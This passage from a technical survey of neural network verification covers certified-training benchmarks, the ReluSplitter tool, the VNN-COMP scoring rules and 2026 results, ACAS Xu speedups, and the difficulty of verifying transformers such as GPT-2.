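| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
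| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Ordinary training has long produced CIFAR-10 classifiers that are more than 90% accurate. Some of the gap may come from the choice of network, but the loss of accuracy clearly grows with ε. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 with the same type of network lowers standard accuracy by 26 points. A likely reason is that larger weights widen the intervals, so training that shrinks the intervals also shrinks the weights, which makes similar classes harder to separate.

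At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the narrow one but has a lower certified accuracy. Better training may still have made it more robust, because the verifiers timed out on some images before reaching a result. If most of those images are robust, the wide network is both more accurate and more robust than the narrow one.

In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. Those alone used about 35 days of computing.

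Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. For each network he sampled two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. The six networks give 60 instances, 18 of which had timed out. The competition allowed about six minutes for each instance, less than the original limit.

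α,β-CROWN did best again, settling 38 of the 60, or 63.3%, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. NeuralSAT settled 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, which never branches, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. The 63.3% is not the success rate to expect on these networks, since timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark and only 5% of the full test set.

### The same function, made harder to verify

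All the comparisons so far involve networks that compute different functions. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University removed that difference with ReluSplitter, a tool that makes stable neurons unstable so that a network is harder to verify, without changing the function it computes.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any number t,

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

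If a neuron is always on, its output is its input z, which can be replaced by t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) for any constant t. If t lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. For a neuron that may be off, putting the replacement expression inside another ReLU keeps the function the same.

On the toy network's smaller region, where x1 is at most 1 and both weighted sums lie between 0.25 and 1.25, both neurons are always on, so y = 2·x1 is at most 2. One pass of bound propagation finds this exactly. Now split both neurons at t = 0.75. The new ReLUs have bounds of −0.5 and 0.5. With the best slopes, the upper bound on each old output h is z/2 + 0.625 instead of z, and adding the two gives

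y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.25 = x1 + 1.25 ≤ 2.25.

The function and its maximum haven't changed, but a verifier that could prove y ≤ 2.1 immediately now has to branch. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how it represents its function. A tool that recognized such pairs could use the identity in reverse to merge them, making the network easier to verify again.

The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter instances, a mix of original and rewritten networks from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and oval21. The rewritten versions had three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN settled all 120, proving 96 and finding counterexamples for 24. NeuralSAT proved 84, PyRAT 70 and SuperSimple 28. SuperSimple's attack still found all 24 counterexamples, as expected, because an attack only evaluates the function and its gradients. The published totals combine original and rewritten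 networks, so they don't measure how much the rewriting slowed each tool. Troxell and colleagues add that unstable neurons are only one of several sources of difficulty, so a benchmark made this way can't test the others.

### Do verifiers only succeed on networks built for them?

A skeptic could attribute these results more to the networks than to the verifiers. If researchers have to train a network specially before they can prove anything about it, the tools may be useless for the networks that people deploy. The "unverifiable" ResNets support this view, as does a 2026 benchmark of three traffic-sign classifiers. These classifiers were trained for accuracy, reached up to 96%, and have at most 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of the benchmark's 45 properties, and no tool proved any.

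But at least 36 of those were false, so no verifier could have proved them, though different training might have helped. The cersyve benchmark gives more direct evidence that training matters. Its 12 networks are safety certificates for simulated control systems, two for each task: one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. The best tools proved six and falsified six. The competition report doesn't match results to networks, but the even split suggests that fine-tuning made false properties true.

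The objection also does not hold for every network. VGGNet16 was not designed for verification, and the ACAS Xu networks were trained only to imitate a table. Verifiers handled both, although the ε for the VGGNet16 result is unknown and the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs.

Designing for provability is normal engineering. Programmers of safety-critical software often avoid recursion and dynamic memory so that analysis tools can check their code. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* lists two requirements for scaling up: better solvers and networks that are easier to verify. The case for designing such networks is convincing for a small controller, where the designer chooses the training method and may lose little by it. It is much weaker for image classifiers. At ε = 8/255, the more accurate of Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks misclassifies 42% of unaltered photographs, and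 few users would accept that in exchange for proofs about a third of the photographs.

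## VNN-COMP: rules, results and network sizes from 2020 to 2026

Most of the recent results in the previous sections come from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Research papers often compare a new verifier's times with older times measured on different hardware, as in several of the comparisons above. In VNN-COMP, the organizers run every tool themselves on the same problems. The purpose is "fair and objective comparison" (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

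### How the scoring works

Each network comes in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and each property in VNN-LIB, which describes what a counterexample would look like. In 2026 the competition began to accept a second version of VNN-LIB, in which one property can involve several networks or the same network run on several inputs.

The tools run on rented Amazon servers that cost the same. Each team chooses one of three machines: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a 24 GB GPU, or one with 8 and a 16 GB GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU.

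Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours. A benchmark with 100 instances could therefore allow 3.6 minutes for each. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded the six-hour maximum, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. Answering faster within the time limit does not earn more points.

A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. If wrong guesses are always detected, a tool that guesses correctly with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points per guess on average, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

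The organizers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A negative result counts as 0. For example, on the benchmark of networks from certified training, α,β-CROWN earned 380 points and NeuralSAT 200, so their scores were 100 and 52.6. The sum of a tool's scores over all benchmarks determines its rank.

The participating teams vote on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half the teams go into the regular track, and others with at least one vote go into the extended track, which has its own ranking. The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones.

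### Nobody checks the proofs

A tool that reports a counterexample must submit the input, and the organizers check it by running the network on it. They have no such check for a report that a property holds, so the tool gets its 10 points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues would like to require proofs that a program can check.

In 2026, a tool called ACT from the University of New South Wales reported proofs for all 200 properties in a benchmark of small vision transformers. The next best, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT came tenth overall and collected ten penalties on other benchmarks. It may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The rules award full points either way unless someone finds a counterexample, and nobody was likely to find one because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images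 for which an attack succeeded. The other tools' scores were scaled against ACT's 200, so α,β-CROWN scored 61.5.

Counterexamples can be debatable too, because an input may break a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Wu (2025) reported such cases in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a November 2025 message to the participants. The organizers therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one. The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

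The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, but its output may miss the forbidden set by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers on the same property and both earn 10 points. This must have happened at least once on a benchmark of 50 properties for adaptive cruise control, because α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51.

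### The winners, year by year

α,β-CROWN has won every ranked edition for which there is a report. University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* describes its win over seven other teams in 2024 as the fourth in four years of taking part, and it won again in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Leading tools | What changed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | common file formats |
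| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | VGGNet16, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet joined the benchmarks |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN, then Marabou | a larger penalty for wrong answers |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN | separate regular and extended tracks |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT | no more bonus for speed |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | a stricter test for counterexamples |

The 2020 edition is missing because it has no official ranking to cite. The competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, describes it as the inaugural competition but names no 2020 winner, and the site's list of yearly reports starts with 2021.

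Scores from different years aren't comparable. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so the maximum in the regular track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The number of competing tools also changes. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams entered that year and one withdrew, which left seven ranked tools. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. A tool can also drop in the ranking without getting worse. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth with the same version of its code, while PyRAT, which overtook it, had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

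### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the regular track's 3,373 instances, and Vibecheck settled 3,108. The table's last column counts answers that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs reported | Falsified | Share settled | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
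| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 52.7% | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 60.7% | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 49.7% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 46.2% | 10 |
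| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 40.9% | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 16.6% | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

SuperSimple, the baseline that never branches, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack can refute most of the false properties in the competition, so branch and bound is useful mainly for proving the true ones.

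Penalties decided third place. The largest benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 instances. NeuralSAT settled 963 of them, but it also gave 86 wrong or unsupported answers. The penalty for these was 12,900 points, which reduced its score on the benchmark to 0. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, its total score would have been 89.2 higher, about one point ahead of PyRAT's. Agate, an early prototype by David Shriver, did worse. A last-minute bug spoiled all its counterexamples, and its 254 proofs did not make up for that.

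The benchmarks cover a wide range of applications. The table shows a selection that earlier sections haven't discussed.

| Benchmark and task | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proved, falsified | Vibecheck: proved, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, filtering sentences for a chatbot | 1,080 | 418, 662 | 418, 662 |
| TinyImageNet, classifying photographs | 200 | 139, 38 | 139, 39 |
| NN4Sys, database lookups and video streaming | 194 | 194, 0 | 184, 0 |
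| MalBeWare, recognizing malware | 150 | 121, 29 | 121, 27 |
| MetaRoom, recognizing objects from a moving camera | 100 | 93, 6 | 93, 6 |
| YOLO, detecting objects in images | 72 | 66, 0 | 64, 0 |
| ml4acopf, predicting power-grid settings | 69 | 62, 6 | 60, 6 |
| Collins RUL, predicting wear of aircraft parts | 62 | 45, 17 | 45, 17 |

Some of these proofs cover only tiny changes or simplified networks. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The YOLO network reads images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original detector with something much smaller. The Collins properties are broader. Some let between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5 to 40%, and others require the predicted lifetime to stay in a given range whenever the inputs stay within given ranges.

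α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 instances without a correct answer. Of these, 205 come from seven benchmarks of image classifiers and detectors: 77 from the vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from a set of small fully connected classifiers, 23 from TinyImageNet, 22 from certified training, 9 from traffic signs and 6 from YOLO. On 13 of the 24 benchmarks it settled everything.

It also won the extended track with the full 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. No tool proved any property in three of that track's benchmarks, because every property in them was false.

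### Vibecheck

The tool in second place was two months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running mostly on Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI in ordinary language what to build and letting it write the code. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

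Ladner and colleagues report that, according to the developers, most of the tool's methods are familiar: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and α-CROWN's tuning of slopes. The tool also has a GPU solver for branch and bound that the developers call "maybe new". Research groups had published all the other methods over the preceding decade. Finding those methods took years, but an agent guided by an expert can now rebuild them quickly. Bak was well placed to guide the agent because he had already developed nnenum, which he and Wehbe also entered, with Eli Pregerson, and which finished eleventh.

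Verification is also a convenient task for a coding agent, because counterexamples are quick to check and several years of public benchmarks come with answers on which the older tools agree. Wehbe and Bak could have used those benchmarks as tests during development, so a high score on old problems would be weak evidence by itself. Results on new problems are better evidence. On the certified-training benchmark, proposed in 2026, Vibecheck settled 33 of 60 instances, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN and 20 for NeuralSAT. It did less well on a new extended-track benchmark that compares ACAS Xu networks with one another, settling 38 of 50 instances, compared with 50 for α,β-CROWN and 40 for PyRAT.

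Vibecheck, a verifier that an AI wrote in two months, received no penalties. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, it found 39 counterexamples, reported 14 proofs and left seven properties undecided. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong or unsupported answer. Without the resulting 150-point penalty, it would have placed first on the benchmark, which its own developers had proposed. Vibecheck's lack of penalties is encouraging evidence that it is correct, but it means only that no other tool in the competition refuted any of its 1,947 proofs.

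Overall, Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN. More than half of the gap comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

The 45 collision-avoidance networks allow a comparison over nine years. Katz and colleagues gave Reluplex 171 combinations of property and network, and it settled 166 in about ten days of computing. The competition uses 186, adding property 2 on the nine networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. A limit of 116 seconds per combination keeps the total just under six hours.

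In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances. Properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each, so the tools' times on them are easy to compare, though PyRAT's times exclude the few seconds it takes to start.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | proved in 50.1 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | timed out | falsified in 1.8 seconds |
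| 8 | falsified in 11.1 hours | falsified in 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | proved in 27.7 hours | proved in 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 1.6 seconds |

For the five properties that Reluplex finished, the speedup is about 6,000 to 47,000 times. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which turned out to be false because the network advises a strong turn for at least one input in its range. Property 1 had taken Reluplex 2.7 hours per proof on average, with four timeouts. PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks, in under three seconds each.

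Better hardware explains only some of this, since nnenum also proved all 139 true properties without a GPU. Most of it must come from tighter bounds and better splitting, in particular splitting on the five inputs, which Bunel and colleagues had already found to work well on these networks.

The Reluplex and 2026 results differ for one of the 36 networks on which Katz and colleagues tried property 2. Reluplex reported one proof and 35 counterexamples. The run times published for 2026, read in the order of the networks, show two proofs and 34 counterexamples. A rounding error is a likely cause, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee of soundness.

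The six new instances of properties 3 and 4 are all false. This fits the earlier guess that "clear of conflict" is acceptable advice in those cases.

### Image classifiers over the years

Progress on images has been slower. The α,β-CROWN team introduced the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2022 with four networks and later kept only two. The BICCOS paper by Zhou, Brix and colleagues gives a rough earlier figure of 125 proofs on 200 properties of CIFAR-100 classifiers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 80.0% of the properties, proving 127 and falsifying 33, and left 40 open.

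The images and hardware may have differed between the two, so the gain of two proofs is only approximate, but it is much smaller than the jump on ACAS Xu. One reason is that the benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could prove, so only the harder proofs remain.

TinyImageNet, from the same developers, has 200 classes instead of 100 and about three times as many inputs. Vibecheck settled 89.0% of its 200 properties and α,β-CROWN settled 88.5%. Both proved 139 properties, but Vibecheck found one more counterexample. NeuralSAT proved 100 properties and PyRAT proved 75.

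The competition added VGGNet16 in 2022. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. As the previous section explained, this network is easier to verify than its size suggests.

In 2026, no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. These are binary networks, in which most weights are +1 or −1 and a neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. This makes them small and fast enough to run on a car's computer. Ordinary gradient attacks fail on them because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump.

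Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara built the benchmark from three networks, three images per network and five values of ε: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. A counterexample for one ε also counts for every larger one. The 36 counterexamples match the number expected if all nine images were vulnerable at an ε of 3 and the nine questions at an ε of 1 were still open. That would mean the networks fail under changes too small for a driver to notice, but the published totals don't show whether this happened.

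### How far the networks have grown

In undated slides, Johnson, one of the competition's organizers, estimates that the size of the networks verifiers can handle has grown about tenfold each year since 2017, "up to hundreds of millions of neurons". The estimate is close for the early years. Reluplex handled 300 ReLUs in 2017, and MIPVerify handled more than 100,000 by 2019. Tenfold yearly growth from 300 would have reached 30 million by 2022, when VGGNet16, with about 13.5 million ReLUs, entered the competition.

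The figure of hundreds of millions probably refers to parameters, since VGGNet16 has 138 million. The estimate has not held since 2022. The largest network with a proved property in the 2026 competition was again VGGNet16, whereas another four years of tenfold growth would have brought the record to 300 billion neurons. The next largest networks are image generators with up to 68 million parameters and lattice networks with up to 67 million. Most benchmarks use far smaller networks. The largest CIFAR-100 network on which α,β-CROWN left any property unresolved has 3.8 million parameters, and the safeNLP networks, which are used in almost a third of all instances, have about 4,000.

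The competition's own rules help limit network size. Every tool has to fit the network and its bounds into 24 GB of GPU memory or less, and the six-hour limit for a whole benchmark leaves little time for each property. A group with a cluster and a week could presumably verify larger networks. But teams choose the benchmarks by vote, and they have no reason to vote for a network that no tool can load.

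### What the ranking can't show

Developers know most of the networks well before the competition starts. They also choose their tool's settings for each benchmark, although in 2025, for example, they had to do so before the organizers published the final test instances. NNV's team says it adapts its whole approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team says its tool runs without tuning. Someone with a new network and no expertise might get worse results from a tuned tool than its score suggests. Partly for this reason, Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple to show how far a non-expert would get with a simple tool and ordinary hardware. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future editions.

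The percentages also depend on how the designers picked the instances, as with the CIFAR-100 and certified-training benchmarks. For the power-grid networks, they adjusted the size of the changes until a standard attack failed. A figure such as 80.0% therefore measures performance on problems of a chosen difficulty, not the share of a user's own properties that a tool would settle.

Many benchmarks return year after year. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and several no longer distinguish between the tools. Nine tools settled at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances, nine settled all 60 instances of an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, and seven settled all 62 Collins instances. Even SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 MalBeWare instances. Each of these benchmarks is still worth 100 points, so a tool that fails on one for a minor reason such as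 an unsupported file format can lose more than it could gain on a hard benchmark.

Scaling the scores also hides failures, because a score of 100 means only that no tool did better. α,β-CROWN got 100 for traffic signs without proving anything, and 100 for certified training with more than a third of the instances unsettled. Because every benchmark has the same weight, one of the 12 instances in cersyve, a set of safety certificates for simulated controllers, counts as much as 90 instances of safeNLP. A raw count of settled instances instead gives large benchmarks more weight. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share of settled instances falls from 93.8% to 90.9% and PyRAT's from 79.4% to 71.2%, which puts PyRAT behind NeuralSAT.

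The teams propose many of the benchmarks themselves, which raises a question of fairness. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24, one of them with colleagues at Northeastern University, but they don't seem to have gained from it. Their tool came first or tied for first on all but three benchmarks, and those three were among the seven. On the other 17 it scored a perfect 1,700, and if only those had counted, its lead over Vibecheck would have been 67.5 points instead of 65.4.

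None of this puts α,β-CROWN's first place in much doubt, since it leads in points, proofs and counterexamples. But the competition has no good way to measure how much verifiers as a group improve from one year to the next, because the tools, instances, machines and rules all change together. Ladner and colleagues propose adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress between years.

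## Transformers and language models: the distance to frontier scale

In 2026, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties unresolved on a set of small vision transformers, more than on any other regular benchmark. Today's language models are also transformers, but they have up to millions of times as many parameters.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and patches of the image in a vision model. It turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and updates these lists in a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small ordinary network, which handles each token separately. An attention layer has several heads, and each head works as follows:

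1. Multiply each token's numbers by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value.
2. Compute a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products.
3. Turn the scores s_j into weights with the softmax function, e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_l). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. Output the average of the values, using these weights.

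An attention head multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, both in computing the attention scores and in taking the weighted average, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

Suppose one entry q of a query lies between 1 and 3, and the matching entry k of a key lies between 2 and 4. No on/off pattern makes q·k linear, so a verifier has to relax it. Since q − 1 and 4 − k are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives the first of these inequalities. The other three follow in the same way:

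- q·k ≤ 4q + k − 4
- q·k ≤ 2q + 3k − 6
- q·k ≥ 2q + k − 2
- q·k ≥ 4q + 3k − 12

At the center, where q = 2 and k = 3, the product is 6 and the bounds are 5 and 7, so each bound is off by 1. Halving both ranges reduces this error to 0.25, but as with z², splitting never removes it completely.

The entries q and k usually depend on the same input. For example, if q = 2 + x and k = 3 − x, with x between −1 and 1, their product is 6 + x − x², which never exceeds 6.25.

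| Method | Upper bound on q·k | Its largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 · 4 | 12 |
| First inequality | 7 + 3x | 10 |
| Second inequality | 7 − x | 8 |
| A quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second | 7 | 7 |

A verifier can tune the mixture by gradient steps, as α-CROWN tunes slopes, but every mixture gives 7 at x = 0. Splitting the range of x at 0 lowers the bound to 6.5.

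The errors also add up. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each score is a sum of 64 products. Relaxing each product separately ignores that they may cancel. For u and v between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows both u·v and −u·v to reach 1 at u = v = 0, so their relaxed sum can reach 2, although the true sum is always 0.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that every method that relaxes one operation at a time has this kind of loss. It also shows that the products, not the softmax, make attention hard. Finding the worst case of a single head is NP-hard even with only two tokens if the query can vary within a box. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time, even with the softmax.

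Ataei's method puts all the pairwise products into one matrix and bounds them together. On every attention head of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

### Softmax and layer normalization

Bounding the softmax weights separately ignores the fact that they add up to 1. For example, suppose two tokens have values 10 and 12, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Separate bounds allow an output from 8.8 to 13.2, which extends below the smaller value and above the larger one. Since the weights must add up to 1, the true range is 10.8 to 11.2.

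Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. Both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a division by an uncertain number. But normalization also limits how loose the bounds can get. With d numbers per token, no normalized number can be larger than √(d − 1), whatever the earlier layers computed. This limit is 2.6 for d = 8 and 27.7 for GPT-2, where d = 768. Normalized numbers are typically about 1 in size, so the limit is much less useful for GPT-2.

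*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these two facts help on a tiny two-layer transformer. The table shows the average width of the output bounds when each input number may change by up to ε.

| Facts used | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Softmax weights add up to 1 | 0.70 | 656 |
| Limit from layer normalization | 1.10 | 8.3 |
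| Both | 0.70 | 7.6 |

### Depth and sequence length

Each block multiplies values whose ranges are already loose from the previous block, so errors multiply with depth. For a four-layer transformer with eight numbers per token, Zhang and colleagues computed the worst-case factor by which each block can amplify a change. The factors were 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7, which multiply to about 57,000. Real changes may grow far less, but a proof based on these factors has to allow for growth of about 57,000 times.

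The same thing happens in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when the embeddings change by up to 0.001. In the first block, CROWN proved this in 43.5% of cases, and an attack showed that the true share was at most 72.7%. In the second block, CROWN proved it in 0.2% of cases, while the upper limit from the attack was 78.1%.

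Longer inputs also make the problem larger. In GPT-2, each attention head computes a score for every token with itself and with each earlier token. The model's 144 heads compute 5,184 scores for 8 tokens and about 76 million for 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 accepts.

The coefficient matrices in CROWN's backward pass also grow with the square of the length. A full matrix takes about 150 MB for 8 tokens of 768 numbers each and 2.5 TB for 1,024 tokens, which is about 5,000 times as much as GPT-2's weights. Roughly half of the entries are 0 because tokens don't depend on later ones, but the number of nonzero entries still grows with the square of the length.

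### From the first transformer verifiers to VNN-COMP

Shi, Zhang and colleagues extended linear bounds to attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues replaced the linear bounds with zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). Their verifier, DeepT, proved robustness within distances 28 times as large on average. It could also prove that a classifier's answer stayed the same when any of the words in a long sentence were replaced by synonyms. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

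The competition's vision transformers are still small, with two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Each pixel value may change by up to 1/255. The designers also replaced layer normalization, which removes one of the difficulties described above. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and left the other 77 unresolved. The weights take up only about 0.3 MB, so their size can't explain why those 77 remain unresolved.

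ACT reported proofs for all 200, but as the previous section explained, a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed on this benchmark. According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, ACT checks its bounds against the results of running the network on sample inputs. This would expose badly wrong bounds, but it could miss a bound that fails only on rare inputs. Until another tool confirms the proofs or someone finds a counterexample, 123 is the safer figure.

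### What researchers have proved about language models

Researchers who apply verification to language models have so far simplified the problem. Some study a toy model or a single part of a real one, and others replace part of the proof with sampling.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines networks that imitate parts of a language model. The table compares these two papers with the work of Ataei and of Zhang and colleagues. None of the methods is complete.

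| Work | Model | Input region | Property | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | small transformers | every possible input | accuracy is at least a stated value | yes |
| Ataei | single heads of GPT-2 (124 million parameters in all) | small changes to the numbers the head reads | the head's output moves no further than a stated limit | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, first block | attention in GPT-2's first block | embeddings change by up to 0.002 | a head's largest weight stays on the same token | yes |
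| Zhang and colleagues, whole model | all of GPT-2 | embeddings change by up to 0.002 | the most likely next token stays the same | no |
| Ladner and Althoff | single layers, mainly of GPT-2 | a box around the layer's inputs for synonyms | the imitation stays within δ of the original | yes, for that box |

The work by Gross and colleagues is the only one in the table that covers every input a model can receive. For a small enough model, running it on every input is a proof. If an input has K numbers and each can take 64 values, there are about 17 million inputs for K = 4. For K = 20 there are about 10^36, which is too many to run, so a proof needs a shorter method.

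Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose its attention is always stronger for larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies the number that gets the most attention. Checking these two facts in the weights takes far less computation than running every input. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

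Their main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". Trained weights contain noise that has no simple explanation. A short proof must use a worst-case bound for each piece of noise, and these bounds add up, much like the errors from separate relaxations.

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using neurons with clearer meanings. Ladner and Althoff asked whether this network still imitates the model closely when synonyms replace words in the input. They ran the synonym variants of a sentence through GPT-2, enclosed the resulting activations at each layer in a box, and used the verifier CORA to bound the difference between the second network and the part of GPT-2 it imitates.

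For one kind of imitation in an early layer, Ladner and Althoff could typically prove that no number differs by more than 1. That isn't very accurate, because swapping in synonyms changes the model's own numbers by about as much. The imitations got worse in later layers. Loose bounds weren't the only cause, because attacks also found larger differences there. When they retrained one imitation to be easier to verify, the proved limit fell by about 90%.

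Checking one block for one sentence took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop. But each box encloses only the values that earlier blocks produced for sampled inputs. Nobody has proved that those blocks' outputs always stay inside the box, so the guarantee covers a single block and doesn't extend to the input text.

### Is the GPT-2 next-token result a proof?

Zhang and colleagues also tried to certify GPT-2 from its embeddings to its output. The property is that the most likely next token stays first among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They tested 50 inputs at each of three distances, at about 22 seconds per input:

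| ε | Reported as certified | Attack found no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

For the 20 most likely tokens, the method replaces the model with a linear approximation around the original input and estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points. For the other 50,237 tokens, it estimates a limit on how far the model's last hidden layer can move by applying 20 sampled changes to the input and doubling the largest movement.

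Doubling the largest movement among 20 samples is not a proof, because the true maximum may be more than twice as large. Even 8 tokens have 6,144 numbers that can change, so 20 samples cover very little of the region. An earlier version used a factor of 1.5, and an attack changed the answer for two inputs that the method had certified. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures but lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. The new factor held up against the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran, but a stronger attack might still change a certified answer.

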